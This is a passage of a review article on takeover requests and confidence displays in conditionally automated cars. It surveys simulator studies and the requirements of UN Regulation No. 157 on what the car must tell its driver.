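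In the message "Please take over, because there is a stopped vehicle ahead", the words "stopped vehicle" come between 2.8 and 3.6 seconds after the message starts. By then, the average driver in the studies Liang and colleagues reviewed has already begun to steer or brake. "Stopped vehicle ahead" takes 1.2 seconds to say, and it is enough if a distinctive tone already means "take over".

A driver who waits for the message to finish loses far more time. One who listens for four seconds and then takes the average 2.72 seconds to act has 0.28 seconds left, or about nine metres at 70 mph. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Kutchek and Jeon in which a few participants waited for a warning sound to end before taking over, which led to a simulated crash. It also cites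 a study by Walch and others in which an alert reading "Fog" made takeovers slower, although drivers felt more comfortable with it.

Speech seems to be a good way to give a reason. In *Investigating effects of multimodal explanations using multiple In-vehicle displays for takeover request* (2023), Lee, Hong and colleagues had 82 people take over in several urgent situations in a simulator. They independently varied whether a cabin light changed colour, whether the instrument cluster stayed plain or showed text on a coloured background, and whether speech accompanied the alert sound.

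Speech generally led to the best takeover times and the fewest errors, followed by text in the instrument cluster. The light had little or no effect. Explanations on two displays worked better than on one or all three. A second display may help drivers who miss the first, but a third gives drivers one more thing to interpret.

### When a reason helps drivers find the hazard

A reason can repay its cost if it shortens the search for the hazard. Suppose a driver would need *s* seconds to find the hazard without help. A message identifies its position *m* seconds after the request, and the driver then needs *l* seconds to look there. If listening doesn't slow the driver's own search, then

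time to find the hazard = the smaller of *s* and (*m* + *l*)

The table uses made-up search times and assumes that a driver needs half a second to look at the right place. The short message has three words and the long one ten, with the position at the end.

| Hazard | No message | Short message | Long message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle straight ahead | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Car approaching from behind in the next lane | 4.0 s | 1.7 s | 4.0 s |

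Neither message can help with the stopped vehicle, because the driver finds it before either message can point it out. If listening or reading slows the search even slightly, the message does harm. The short message saves 2.3 seconds in finding the car behind, but the long one arrives too late to save any time.

The best support for this comes from a simulator experiment on hidden hazards, places where a danger might emerge but had not yet. Younger drivers heard one of four alerts, as little as four seconds before a hazard could emerge and control passed to them. The first was a general alert, the second gave the risky feature of the road and its location, the third gave the threat and what to do about it, and the fourth combined the second and third.

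Drivers who heard about the risky feature and its location were almost 40% more successful at looking for the hidden hazards than those who heard the general alert or the threat and the required action. Telling drivers the threat and action as well as the feature and location brought no further improvement. Earlier studies with general alerts had suggested that drivers need at least eight seconds to regain adequate situation awareness. A well-chosen message might therefore make a short time budget less dangerous, although this result concerns only where drivers looked.

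A visual cue seems to help in the same circumstances. In a master's thesis at the University of Guelph, Cortens compared a sound-only alert with one that added a head-up display. Drivers with the display gripped the wheel sooner and scored higher on situation awareness. The advantage was largest when they had to turn their heads directly left or right to see the hazard.

These results suggest that the cause of a takeover can differ from what the driver most needs to know. "Front sensor blocked" is a useful reason, but it doesn't help the driver spot a car in the next lane. With "Roadworks ahead", the roadworks may be easy to see while the danger comes from behind. When the car can give the cause earlier, it can reserve the takeover request for telling the driver what to look at.

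### Naming roadworks that people could already see

Colley and colleagues tested several levels of detail online. They showed 225 people a one-minute video of an automated car approaching roadworks on a motorway. Eight groups saw a takeover request 11 seconds before the end, and a ninth saw no request, as if the automation had failed silently.

Some requests showed only that a takeover was necessary, and others gave the reason. More detailed requests showed data such as distances, nearby vehicles and the speed limit, or highlighted relevant objects directly in the road scene. Each kind had one version with spoken information and one without. Afterwards, people answered four questions: how many people were at the roadworks, what the speed limit there was, whether their car had overtaken a truck, and what colour the vehicle ahead was. The table gives the average number of correct answers, with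 25 people in each group.

| Content of the request | Without speech | With speech |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover needed | 1.16 | 1.12 |
| Reason for the takeover | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Distances, speed limit and nearby vehicles | 1.72 | 1.40 |
| Highlights in the road scene | 1.72 | 1.84 |
| No request | 1.72 | – |

Adding the reason made almost no difference. Viewers who saw no request did as well as most of those who saw detailed requests. They did slightly better than those who saw only the reason, but that difference was not significant.

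The advantage of the detailed versions is also narrow. Without speech, the group that saw the distances and speed limit gave 14 more correct answers in total than the group that saw only the reason. The speed limit question accounts for the whole difference, with 16 correct answers in the first group and two in the second. The extra data seem to have helped people answer the one question whose answer was on the screen, without making them notice more of the traffic.

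People who saw the highlights rated their own situation awareness at 22.5 on average, compared with 16.0 for those who saw no request, but both groups answered the same number of questions correctly.

Colley and colleagues conclude that telling people they need to take over is enough. Their results show that people want a request, since those who didn't get one rated the warning much lower. But the experiment was a poor test of whether reasons help. The researchers told viewers to watch the whole journey attentively, so nobody had to look up from a film and work out what was happening. The roadworks were in plain view, and nobody had to steer. The number of workers and the colour of the car ahead also have little to do with choosing a safe lane.

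The paper is less convincing on speech. It says in its discussion that adding speech significantly reduced what people noticed, but the average fell only from 1.44 to about 1.39, and the results section reports a significant effect only for level of detail. Lee's finding that speech improved takeovers is more relevant to design because Lee's participants actually had to take over.

Colley and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to detailed messages, which is that a car with all the information the driver needed could perhaps have driven through the roadworks itself. This objection applies less to a car that has reached the end of its approved road, or whose rules forbid it to continue, than to one that can't interpret the scene, because the former may still detect surrounding traffic well.

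### Describing the traffic or telling the driver what to do

A request can also include a recommended action. This could save time by sparing the driver a decision, but only if the car can identify which action is safe and the driver understands the signal quickly.

Huang and Pitts (2022), in *To Inform or to Instruct?*, compared two kinds of vibration pattern in a car seat. Informative patterns indicated where surrounding vehicles or obstacles were, while instructional patterns indicated which manoeuvre to make. Only the instructional patterns led to slower responses and higher peak acceleration than vibrations with no pattern.

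*Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss*, a 2026 preprint by Chu, Lo and Huang, reports that Huang and Pitts tested 24 people and found marginally faster responses to instructional signals than to informative ones. That is hard to reconcile with a result in which only the instructional patterns slowed drivers down. The preprint also cites a study of 21 people in which informative displays had the marginal advantage. The samples are small and the effects weak, so neither approach has been shown to be faster.

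In the preprint's own experiment, roadworks blocked the middle lane, and the 40 participants had to brake and then move left or right around them while other cars followed in the adjacent lanes. The takeover request was a symbol, a seat vibration or both, with no sound. Some requests gave no further information, some indicated which way to go, and others showed on which side another car was approaching from behind.

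Drivers made their first input after 1.45 seconds with the plain alert, 1.58 seconds with information about the approaching car and 1.61 seconds with an instruction. At 60 mph, a car travels about 3.5 metres in the extra 0.13 seconds that the information added. This delay is short compared with the time a ten-word sentence takes. It arose mainly when drivers had to decode unfamiliar vibrations, and it disappeared when the request was only a symbol on the screen.

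Drivers seem to have manoeuvred more gently when the request included information about the approaching car. When the request combined a symbol with vibration, peak acceleration averaged 9.1 m/s² with the plain alert, 8.1 with an instruction and 7.6 with the information. All three are harsh, since 7.6 m/s² is close to emergency braking. Acceleration was higher when the same information came through vibration alone than when drivers also saw the symbol. Takeover times were longest, at 2.94 seconds on average, when drivers received the instruction on which way to go through vibration alone.

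Chu and colleagues suggest using a plain alert when drivers have very little time to take over and a more informative one when they have more. This seems sensible, but their experiment didn't test it because it didn't vary how much time drivers had. Every signal was also correct, so the results don't show what happens when an instruction directs drivers towards a vehicle that the car has failed to detect.

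### "Please take over" or a warning about the cars behind

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, used both a plain request and one that named the risk. Forty-one people sat in a real car cockpit surrounded by a projected motorway. Each took back control 32 times as the car approached roadworks at 100 km/h, for 1,312 takeovers in all. Half the requests were just "Please take over". The other half also mentioned roadworks ahead and vehicles behind, for example "Take over. Road construction ahead. Be aware of vehicles behind you."

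That second message has 11 words and would take 4.4 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. The drivers had 4, 6, 8 or 10 seconds, depending on the trial. In the 4-second trials, a spoken version would still be playing its last part, about vehicles behind, when the car reached the roadworks.

Sun and colleagues designed the experiment to develop a model that predicts unsafe takeovers from a driver's first movements. To obtain a wide range of behaviour, they varied the wording of the message, the loudness and pitch of the alert, whether a banner appeared on the screen, the time budget and what drivers were doing beforehand. The data could still be valuable for comparing the two messages. The 200 crashes the researchers sampled were about 57% of the total, which implies about 350 crashes, or roughly one in every four takeovers. Each driver received both kinds of message equally often, so crash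 rates could be compared without a new experiment.

One reported crash suggests what the longer message might achieve. The driver had eight seconds to take over and braked after about one, 190 metres before the roadworks, which is an excellent takeover time by the usual measure. The driver then moved into the next lane and, 9.4 seconds after taking control, collided with a car coming from behind. Hearing about the roadworks would have added little, because the driver had ample time to see them and was already avoiding them. A short warning about the car behind, given early or just before the lane change, might have prevented the crash.

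### When the reason is wrong

All these messages were meant to be accurate, but a real car can misread the road and give a false reason for a request. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents* found that unreliable information can make drivers comply with fewer requests. A false reason can also make them look in the wrong place.

Reporting the wrong location of a hazard is probably more dangerous than reporting the wrong cause of a takeover request. If the car reports fog when the problem is a dirty sensor, the driver may be puzzled but will still look ahead. If it reports another vehicle on the left when that vehicle is on the right, the driver may check the left mirror and steer right, toward it.

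Average performance can hide this danger. In the earlier example, a driver finds the approaching car in 4 seconds unaided and in 1.7 seconds with a correct short message. If one message in ten named the wrong side, and drivers then took 5.5 seconds, the average with messages would be about 2.1 seconds, well below the unaided 4 seconds. But after a wrong message, a driver with a seven-second budget would have only 1.5 seconds left, half as much as without any message. Drivers who have learned that the message is usually right may not check the other side at all.

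People also seem to take in displayed facts easily. Colley and colleagues mention the risk of showing a wrong speed limit and cite a 2020 case in which a strip of tape on a 35 mph sign made two Teslas accelerate as if the limit were 85 mph. In their own study, people seem to have taken the limit largely from the display, and they would probably have taken a wrong one just as easily.

A car can reduce the harm by making its message no more specific than its sensor data supports. If the sensors have detected a vehicle but can't place it in a lane, "Check both mirrors" is safer than a guess. But careful wording can't help when the system doesn't detect its own uncertainty, as with an unnoticed sensor failure.

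### Reasons written by language models

Language models could write a message for each situation instead of choosing from a fixed list. *Safety-Aware Evaluation of LLM-Generated Driver Intervention Messages through Multi-Task Risk Fusion* (Inoshita, 2026) presents such a system for warning drivers who are tired, angry or distracted. These warnings are not takeover requests, but they raise the same question of how to judge a message that nobody has written or tested in advance.

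The system labels the traffic, the car's movement, and the driver's emotion and behaviour. Each label has a risk value between 0 and 1, which the system multiplies by its confidence in the label. A weighted sum of the four results gives an overall risk score. A language model uses that score and the recent history to write the warning.

A message based only on risk multiplied by confidence could not show whether the system had detected a serious risk with low confidence or a moderate risk with certainty. Dozing off, for example, has a risk value of 1. If the system is 40% confident that the driver is dozing, the score is 0.4, and the driver may be asleep or fully alert. A certain detection of something with a risk value of 0.4 gets the same score.

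Inoshita rates each message on whether its tone matches the risk, how well it fits the situation, how concise it is, how much mental effort it requires and how acceptable the driver is likely to find it. Part of the rating comes from simple rules and the rest from other language models. The ratings from three different models largely agreed. Messages based on all four kinds of label scored 9.1% higher for fit than messages from fixed rules.

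Agreement between models shows that the rating is consistent, but the models could all give a high rating to a message that real drivers find slow or confusing. An experiment with drivers could show which of the five qualities, if any, predict driving performance. In Wiehr's study, the drawback of the long explanation became clear only when people heard it while playing a game and waiting to take over.

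Inoshita also tested wrong labels and found that mistakes about the driver's emotion reduced message quality the most. A language model can write just as fluently from a false label as from a true one. In the position paper *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, Feng (2026) warns that plausible wording can change people's confidence in a car without changing what the car can do. Even a paraphrase may alter how certain a message sounds or what it seems to permit. "Roadworks ahead, get ready" and "There may be roadworks ahead" could come from the same data, but a driver might put down a book after the first and keep reading after the second.

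Feng adds that a conversational car could use up time by asking questions. At 70 mph, the car travels more than 150 metres during a five-second exchange about whether the driver is ready. For urgent requests, a carmaker could have the language model select from a small set of short sentences already tested with drivers, and let it write its own explanations only when the car is still driving itself and there are minutes to spare.

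## Whether a confidence figure changes the decision to intervene

After a takeover request, a Level 3 driver must take over. Before one, a driver who knows where a hazard is must still choose whether to leave the automation on, take over early or do something in between, such as having the car slow down. A confidence figure could guide this choice, but drivers can't tell from a number like 98% whether confidence is low enough that they should act.

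### When taking over is worth the interruption

Suppose the automation will fail on the next stretch of road with probability *p* if the driver leaves it on. If the driver takes over, the driver will fail with probability *q*. A failure costs *L*, and taking over costs *c* because it interrupts whatever the driver was doing. The average costs are then

leave the automation on: *pL*

take over: *qL* + *c*

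Taking over is cheaper when *pL* is greater than *qL* + *c*. Dividing by *L* gives the rule:

take over if *p* > *q* + *c*/*L*

For illustration, let *q* be 0.5%, *c* be 1 and *L* be 100. The threshold is then 0.5% + 1% = 1.5%.

| Displayed confidence | Chance of failure | Cost of leaving it on | Cost of taking over | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.0 | 1.5 | Leave it on |
| 98% | 2% | 2.0 | 1.5 | Take over |

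The two figures look almost the same, but they call for opposite choices because the chance of failure doubles.

A serious crash is far more than 100 times as bad as an interrupted film. As *L* grows, *c*/*L* shrinks towards zero, and the rule simplifies to taking over when the car is more likely to fail than the driver is. The display gives drivers only the first of these probabilities, and they don't know the second, *q*.

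That probability also changes with the conditions. Thick fog impairs both the car's sensors and the driver's view. If fog raises *p* to 4% and *q* to 5%, the driver should leave the automation on even though its confidence has dropped to 96%. A driver who has just put down a tablet is also more likely to fail than one who has been watching the road for 20 seconds. So if there is time, looking up before deciding is often better than taking over at once.

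A third option can change the answer again. Suppose slowing down halves the automation's chance of failure but adds a loss of 0.3 for the extra time. The average loss from slowing down is then 1.3 at 98% confidence and 0.8 at 99%, in both cases lower than the loss from taking over or carrying on. Slowing down is therefore the best choice at either confidence figure, and the difference between them no longer affects the decision.

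A percentage also needs a time or distance attached to it. If the chance of failure is 1% per minute and the minutes are independent, the chance of at least one failure in half an hour is about 26%. A driver who sees "99%" can't tell whether it refers to the next minute or the rest of the journey.

### Coarse displays and wrong percentages

If seven bars divide the range from 0 to 100% evenly, the seventh fills at about 86%. A full row could then mean 99% or 98%, so it wouldn't help in choosing between the options in the example. Rounding to the nearest 5% would turn both figures into 100%.

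However, a coarse display can work well if it changes at the right threshold. A single light that came on whenever confidence fell below 98.5% would be enough for drivers to apply the rule. In *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving*, Shull, Gaspar and colleagues tested a three-stage display. Their results suggest that it may improve later takeovers when it combines sound and images, compared with images alone or no feedback.

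The problem with a single light is that the carmaker has to choose one threshold for everyone. In *An Exploratory Study of Driver Response to Reduced System Confidence Notifications*, Tijerina, Blommer and colleagues (2016) call this "essentially a policy decision", based on the perceived drawbacks and benefits of keeping the automation on. For a driver on an important call, *c* might be 5 and the threshold 5.5%. For one who is only looking out of the window, *c* might be 0.1 and the threshold 0.6%. A percentage lets each driver decide, but a crash can also harm other road users, whom the driver on the call may not take into account.

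Errors in the percentage matter only if they lead to the wrong choice. In that case, the average extra cost is *L* multiplied by the distance between the true *p* and the threshold. With the same illustrative numbers:

| Displayed confidence | True confidence | Choice based on the display | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97% | Leave it on | 1.5 |
| 98% | 99.5% | Take over | 1.0 |
| 90% | 95% | Take over | 0 |

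The last display is the furthest from the truth but does no harm, because taking over is the right choice either way.

Drivers would struggle to discover such errors themselves. If a car displays 99% on 1,000 stretches of road, it should fail on about ten of them. If it fails on 30, the true figure is 97%, but drivers are unlikely to keep count over so many stretches. *Effect of Reliability Its Framing and Error Bias on Trust* (2025) cites earlier research showing that people are not sensitive to a system's reliability unless they get feedback about it or an accurate description of it.

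### Pilots and an icing aid

The clearest evidence that a changing confidence figure can improve decisions comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) studied a neural-network decision aid that helped pilots detect and handle icing. Ice can stall either the wings or the tail, and the two stalls require opposite corrections, so a pilot who follows wrong advice can make things worse.

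Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the other half also got continual updates on its confidence. Pilots who got the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing, were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working, and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely.

Under the intervention rule, updated confidence figures should help drivers decide when to take over, whereas an overall reliability figure only helps people decide whether to use a system at all. Suppose a car's confidence is 99.5% on four-fifths of its journeys and 96% on the rest. Its average confidence is 98.8%, so a driver who knows only the average should never take over, and the average loss is 1.2. A driver who sees the current figure can leave the automation on at 99.5% and take over at 96%, which lowers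 the average loss to 0.7.

The pilots' reversals also suggest that they used the confidence information for individual decisions, rather than trusting the aid more or less in general. But the updates may have helped partly by keeping the pilots' attention on the icing problem. Instructor pilots on an approach are also trained and already watching their instruments, unlike a driver who is watching a film.

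In an earlier experiment, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no decision aid, nine had one that described the icing, and nine had one that told them what to do. Accurate information from either aid improved performance, but inaccurate information made pilots do worse than those with no aid, especially when it came as a command. Confidence updates could protect pilots from bad advice, but only if the reported confidence falls when the advice is wrong.

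### When confidence and reliability don't match

In *Sometimes right, sometimes wrong*, Lee and Pitts had twenty drivers use a simulated semi-autonomous car whose confidence display was not always accurate. The drivers made more correct takeover decisions and trusted the car more when the displayed confidence matched the system's reliability.

The intervention rule predicts this result for people who act on the figure. The result also suggests that drivers paid attention to the display, since a figure they ignored is unlikely to have improved their decisions. But it doesn't show that they weighed probabilities and consequences. A driver who took over whenever the number looked low would also choose better with an accurate display. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because the study had only 20 participants.

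Tijerina's experiment gives more detail about what drivers do when warnings are often unnecessary. Thirty-four people drove for 32 minutes on a simulated motorway with 16 places where the car might lose track of its lane. The notifications of reduced confidence told drivers to be especially vigilant, without requiring them to take over. The researchers varied three things between drivers:

- how often a real failure followed a notification
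- whether the car would drift towards a busy lane or a wide shoulder
- whether the driver could see why it was drifting

Tijerina and colleagues found that drivers were least likely to take over before the car drifted when failures seldom followed the notifications and the cause was not visible. Some of these drivers also responded later. When every notification preceded a real failure, fewer drivers responded late. The researchers discuss this as a "cry wolf" effect.

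Drivers who take over less often after unreliable notifications aren't necessarily making a mistake. If only a few of the notifications are followed by a failure, *p* after a notification is lower, and leaving the automation on may well be the better choice under the rule. The late responses are more worrying, because a driver with good reason not to take over can still look up.

The rule also predicts that drivers will take over more readily when the car might drift into a busy lane than onto a wide shoulder, because *L* is greater. But early takeovers were rarest with unreliable notifications and an invisible cause, whichever way the car would drift. Drivers may have responded to the notification without considering the stakes. The evidence is limited because the three factors, with two levels each, make eight combinations, and each had about four drivers.

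Missed events may be worse than false alarms. In *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, drivers could choose whether to take over after an alert. When the car failed to recognise events, their trust fell sharply and they took over more slowly. A confidence figure that is too high resembles a missed event because neither prompts the driver to act.

### A model of drivers' choices

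Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, measured how much people value the possible outcomes of three driving decisions, then tested whether their choices fitted those values. The decisions were whether to avoid a possible collision at an intersection, whether to overtake and which route to take. In each, the car suggested one of two options, and the driver could accept or reject it.

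First, 315 people rated the outcomes on a 21-point scale from −10 to 10. They assumed that the car's suggestions were always correct, so a suggestion to avoid meant that there really was a danger. The average ratings for the collision task were:

| Driver's choice | Avoiding is correct | Not avoiding is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 5.57 | 0.25 |
| Do not avoid | −3.96 | 2.77 |

If the car is right with probability *a*, the value of a choice is its rating when the car is right multiplied by *a*, plus its rating when the car is wrong multiplied by 1 − *a*. Zhang's "optimal perceived gain" is the total for someone who always makes the choice with the higher value, and the "actual achieved gain" is the total for the choices a person really makes. When the car suggests not avoiding, the values come out as follows:

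| Stated accuracy | Value of following the suggestion | Value of avoiding anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.08 | 2.38 |
| 90% | 2.10 | 0.78 |
| 99% | 2.70 | 0.30 |

Following the car's suggestion becomes the better choice once its accuracy reaches about 79%. But when the car suggests avoiding, the driver should follow even at 60%, because an unnecessary manoeuvre is much less harmful than a collision.

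The driver makes the same kind of comparison as in the intervention rule, but accepts a 21% chance that the car is wrong, compared with 1.5% in the earlier example. The rating scale probably explains much of this difference. With whole numbers up to 10, nobody can rate one loss as more than ten times as bad as another, so people can't show how much worse a crash is than a short delay. The model may therefore count some dangerous choices as optimal.

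The ratings for overtaking are also hard to believe. In the published table, overtaking against the car's advice is rated a slight gain (0.55), while staying behind when the car advises overtaking is rated a loss (−2.74). That would make a risk of collision preferable to losing a little time. The two numbers may be in the wrong places.

### What people did at 60%, 90% and 99%

In Zhang's second study, 54 people made the choices at a driving simulator with a monitor and keyboard. At the start of each of 36 trials, a voice said that the system was 60%, 90% or 99% accurate. The car drove for up to a minute and then made a suggestion. The picture froze until the participant pressed a key, and participants did not learn whether their choices had been right.

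People followed more suggestions when the stated accuracy was higher, with a significant increase between 60% and 90%. This is good evidence that the number influenced their choices. However, the share of suggestions they followed was always below the stated accuracy. According to the average ratings, they should have followed every suggestion at 90% and 99% in all three tasks.

Some people may have followed about nine suggestions in ten because the car was right nine times in ten. Psychologists call this probability matching. It feels sensible but lowers accuracy. If the car is right 90% of the time, someone who always follows it is also right 90% of the time, while someone who follows nine suggestions in ten at random is right only 82% of the time. But the averages can't show whether individuals did this, or whether some nearly always followed the car while others often preferred the safer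 option.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people with enough time choose rationally, stressing that participants' gain was on average only 15.4% below the optimum. This small gap doesn't prove that people weighed probabilities. In the collision task, someone who ignored both the accuracy and the suggestion and always chose to avoid would be 0%, 18% and 29% below the optimum at the three accuracy levels, or about 16% on average. The interviews give somewhat better evidence that people did weigh them, since one participant described assigning a profit to each task and trying to maximise the total given the car's accuracy.

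A third study, also with 54 people, kept the stated accuracy at 90% but varied the time people had to decide. The gap from the optimum was 24% with 2.5 seconds, 38% with 1.5 seconds and 49% with half a second. With half a second, people followed the car more often in the collision task and chose the cautious option more often in the other two. One participant said, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear."

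The suggestions in this study were apparently right only half the time, because each pair of trials included one correct and one incorrect outcome. Participants got no feedback, so they couldn't have noticed. On a real road, a driver who relied on such a system's stated 90% confidence would soon be in trouble.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an alarm could slow people down at the right moments. Eight people did the tasks with no alarm, with three beeps before every suggestion, or with beeps only where the earlier studies had shown that people choose badly. They achieved 29% of the optimum with no alarm, 41% with constant beeps and 79% with selective beeps. Participants said that constant beeping made them indifferent, which fits Tijerina's results. But each person did only 12 trials per condition, and the researchers generated the trials at random, so the decisions may have been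 easier in some conditions than in others.

### A probability, an alarm or a sign of quality

Drivers could use a confidence figure in at least three ways. They could treat it as a probability and weigh it against the stakes. They could treat it as an alarm and intervene whenever it falls below some level. Or they could take it as a general sign of how good the car is, which would change how much they trust the car but not help them decide whether to intervene in a particular case.

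The best evidence for the first comes from people who viewed a frozen screen with no time limit. Even under those conditions, the results are consistent with people making only a rough distinction between a poor system at 60% and a good one at 90%. When the consequences of a failure are serious, the difference between 90% and 99% should matter too, because it cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 1%.

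A low confidence figure doesn't always make people intervene faster. In *Can you rely on me?*, Peintner, Manger and Riener (2022) had 49 people use a simulated car that was unsure what a pedestrian would do. The car displayed its intended decision, and people could enter their own choice to stop or drive through. They took longer to do so when the car also displayed a confidence value, and longest when that value was low. They may have spent the time judging the pedestrian for themselves, which is reasonable if the car's judgment is doubtful, but at 50 km/h the car travels 14 metres in each extra second. People also trusted the car less and found it less usable when it displayed the confidence value.

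Drivers' initial trust in a car also affects how they act on information about its reliability. In *An Investigation of Drivers’ Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) had 42 people watch 30 videos of takeover situations with a system that was 95%, 80% or 70% accurate. Reported trust rose with accuracy, but behaviour also depended on whether people had started out trusting the system too much or too little. Two drivers could therefore see the same 98% confidence figure, report similar trust and make different choices.

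People seem to use a system's confidence as a rough guide to how careful to be, and they can respond to changes in it from one case to the next. There is little evidence that drivers apply anything like the intervention rule, and almost none that they could do so within a few seconds. The result most directly relevant to safety, the reduction in stalls, comes from 30 professional pilots. The experiments with drivers are mostly small, and Zhang's larger ones recorded key presses rather than driving.

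Carmakers therefore can't realistically expect drivers to notice a drop in confidence from 99% to 98% and know to act at that moment. If that drop matters, the carmaker has to work out the threshold in advance and mark it with a distinct signal that shows drivers what to do.

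## What a Level 3 car must tell its driver: UN Regulation No. 157

International rules already specify part of the signal that a Level 3 driver gets. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer and control speed on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic. The regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. Carmakers must show official testers that a model meets the requirements before an authority approves it.

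The first version limited these systems to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but a car may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place when the driver doesn't respond.

### When the car has to ask

The regulation calls a takeover request a "transition demand", and the timing of the demand depends on its cause. For a planned event, meaning one known in advance, such as the motorway exit on the driver's route, the car must issue the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds.

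An unplanned event is one the system doesn't know about in advance but that is very likely to happen at some point. The regulation's examples are roadworks, bad weather, approaching emergency vehicles, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. The car must make its request as soon as it detects such an event, or any failure that stops it from meeting the regulation's requirements.

The rule for planned events implies a minimum distance, although the regulation doesn't state one. The car must normally give the driver at least ten seconds before it starts to stop, and should then brake at no more than 4 m/s². If it holds its speed *v* until it brakes, then

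minimum distance = 10*v* + *v*²/8

This comes to about 201 metres at 60 km/h and 524 metres at 130 km/h. At those speeds, the driver would reach the exit 12 to 15 seconds after the request began. The car may have had the exit in its planned route since the start of the journey, but the regulation doesn't require it to notify the driver any earlier.

Unplanned events can leave much less time. A car approved for 60 km/h must be able to detect objects at least 46 metres ahead, a distance it covers in 2.8 seconds at that speed. The average driver in the studies Liang and colleagues reviewed would only just have started to act by then. The regulation therefore requires the car to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle without the driver's help, and to keep driving while it waits for the driver to take over.

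Many simulated cars do not behave as the UN rules require. In Kunze's fog experiment, the automation switched off as it issued the request to take over. A car that met the rules would have kept control and braked for the stationary vehicle. It would also have had to slow down if the fog had shortened the range of its sensors. A detection range of 90 metres is enough for 100 km/h at most, and the simulated car was travelling at 113 km/h. Designers can therefore learn more from such experiments about severe failures, which can leave a car unable to meet the requirements, than about ordinary requests.

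The driver's behaviour can also trigger a takeover request. The car must issue one if the driver unbuckles the seat belt, leaves the seat for more than a second, or deliberately uses the brake, accelerator or indicator. It must also monitor whether the driver is available, using at least two signs such as blinking and conscious head movements. If it can't confirm two signs within 30 seconds, it must warn the driver. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car must issue a takeover request.

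### If the driver does not respond

As soon as a request begins, the car must suspend films, games and other non-driving activities on its own displays. The experiment in which a message interrupted a documentary suggests that this will make people look up, but it won't interrupt a driver who is reading a book or using a phone.

Within four seconds, the request must become more urgent and include a warning the driver can feel, unless the car is stationary. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", no sooner than ten seconds after the request started. It switches on its hazard lights and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be its own lane. The system then switches off, and the driver can't use it again until they restart the car. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre immediately.

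The regulation sets ten seconds as a minimum, but Mercedes-Benz made it the maximum for Drive Pilot, according to Self Drive News' *A system for conditionally automated driving can be ordered for S-Class*.

Drivers can take over by steering, braking or accelerating while they hold the wheel. They can also take over just by holding the wheel, if the car confirms that they are attentive. Drivers count as attentive if they are looking mainly at the road ahead, looking at the mirrors, or facing the driving task. A driver who is reading the reason for a handover on a central screen may be doing none of these, so the message could delay the handover it was meant to help with.

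### What the car must show

The regulation lists what the car has to indicate and the kinds of signal it must use.

| What the car must indicate | Minimum signal |
|---|---|
| The system is on | A symbol, plus a visual signal near the driver's view of the road |
| The system is unavailable when the driver tries to switch it on | Visual |
| The system has switched off | Visual, plus sound unless a request with sound came first |
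| A failure that stops the system from meeting the requirements | Visual, unless the system is off |
| A takeover request | Visual, plus sound or a warning the driver can feel |
| A minimum risk manoeuvre | Visual, plus sound or a warning the driver can feel |
| An emergency manoeuvre | Visual |
| An automatic lane change | Visual |

The request must also include a picture of hands and a steering wheel. This picture "may be accompanied by additional explanatory text or warning symbols", so the car doesn't have to give the reason for the request. If part of the system has failed, the car must indicate a failure, but it doesn't have to identify the faulty part. At a motorway exit, in heavy rain or where the lane markings end, the car can meet the requirements with the picture and the warning signals alone.

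When unbuckling triggers a takeover request, the carmaker may use the seat-belt reminder in place of the request's usual sound. Drivers already know what that reminder means, so they can tell the reason for the request without extra words.

The provisions on driver information don't require a confidence display either. The signal near the driver's view of the road stays constant while the system works normally and changes when a request begins, so it looks the same in clear air and in thickening fog. Yet the car must continuously check how far its sensors can detect objects and lower its maximum speed if that distance shrinks, so it has some of the information a confidence display would need. The driver may notice only that the car has slowed, which could also be because of traffic.

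### Reasons the car records but need not display

The regulation does require the car to record the date, time and reason for each request. The eight categories of reason are a planned event, an unplanned event, an unavailable driver, an absent or unbuckled driver, a system failure, and driver input through the brake, the accelerator or the indicator. The record must survive a crash of the severity used in standard impact tests. An investigator could learn that a system failure caused the request even if the driver saw only an unexplained warning light.

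Displaying the recorded category would not help drivers much, because roadworks, fog and missing lane markings would all appear as "unplanned event". A useful message would need more specific categories than the regulation uses for its records.

The explanation is optional, so a car can be approved under Regulation No. 157 without giving one. Mercedes-Benz launched Drive Pilot in Germany in May 2022, on 13,191 kilometres of approved motorway. BMW's Personal Pilot L3 followed, but Mercedes-Benz has since left its system out of the revised S-Class, and BMW has left its own out of the revised 7 Series. This leaves few new cars in which drivers could compare the two companies' messages.

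The American edition of Mercedes-Benz's *S-Class DRIVE PILOT Supplement* tells owners that the car stores the time of each prompt to take back control. The data stay in the car, and owners can have them read out. In principle, an owner could check when a puzzling request occurred, although the time alone doesn't explain why the car made it.

The reasons a car requests a takeover can also change after a driver has learned them. In June 2025, Mercedes-Benz's American arm, MBUSA (2025), announced a software update that made Drive Pilot available in more situations, including certain construction zones. After the update, a driver who had learned to expect a takeover request at all roadworks would have been wrong about some of them. An up-to-date message in the car can correct that belief more reliably than a manual from the year of purchase.

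### What the newer UN rules add

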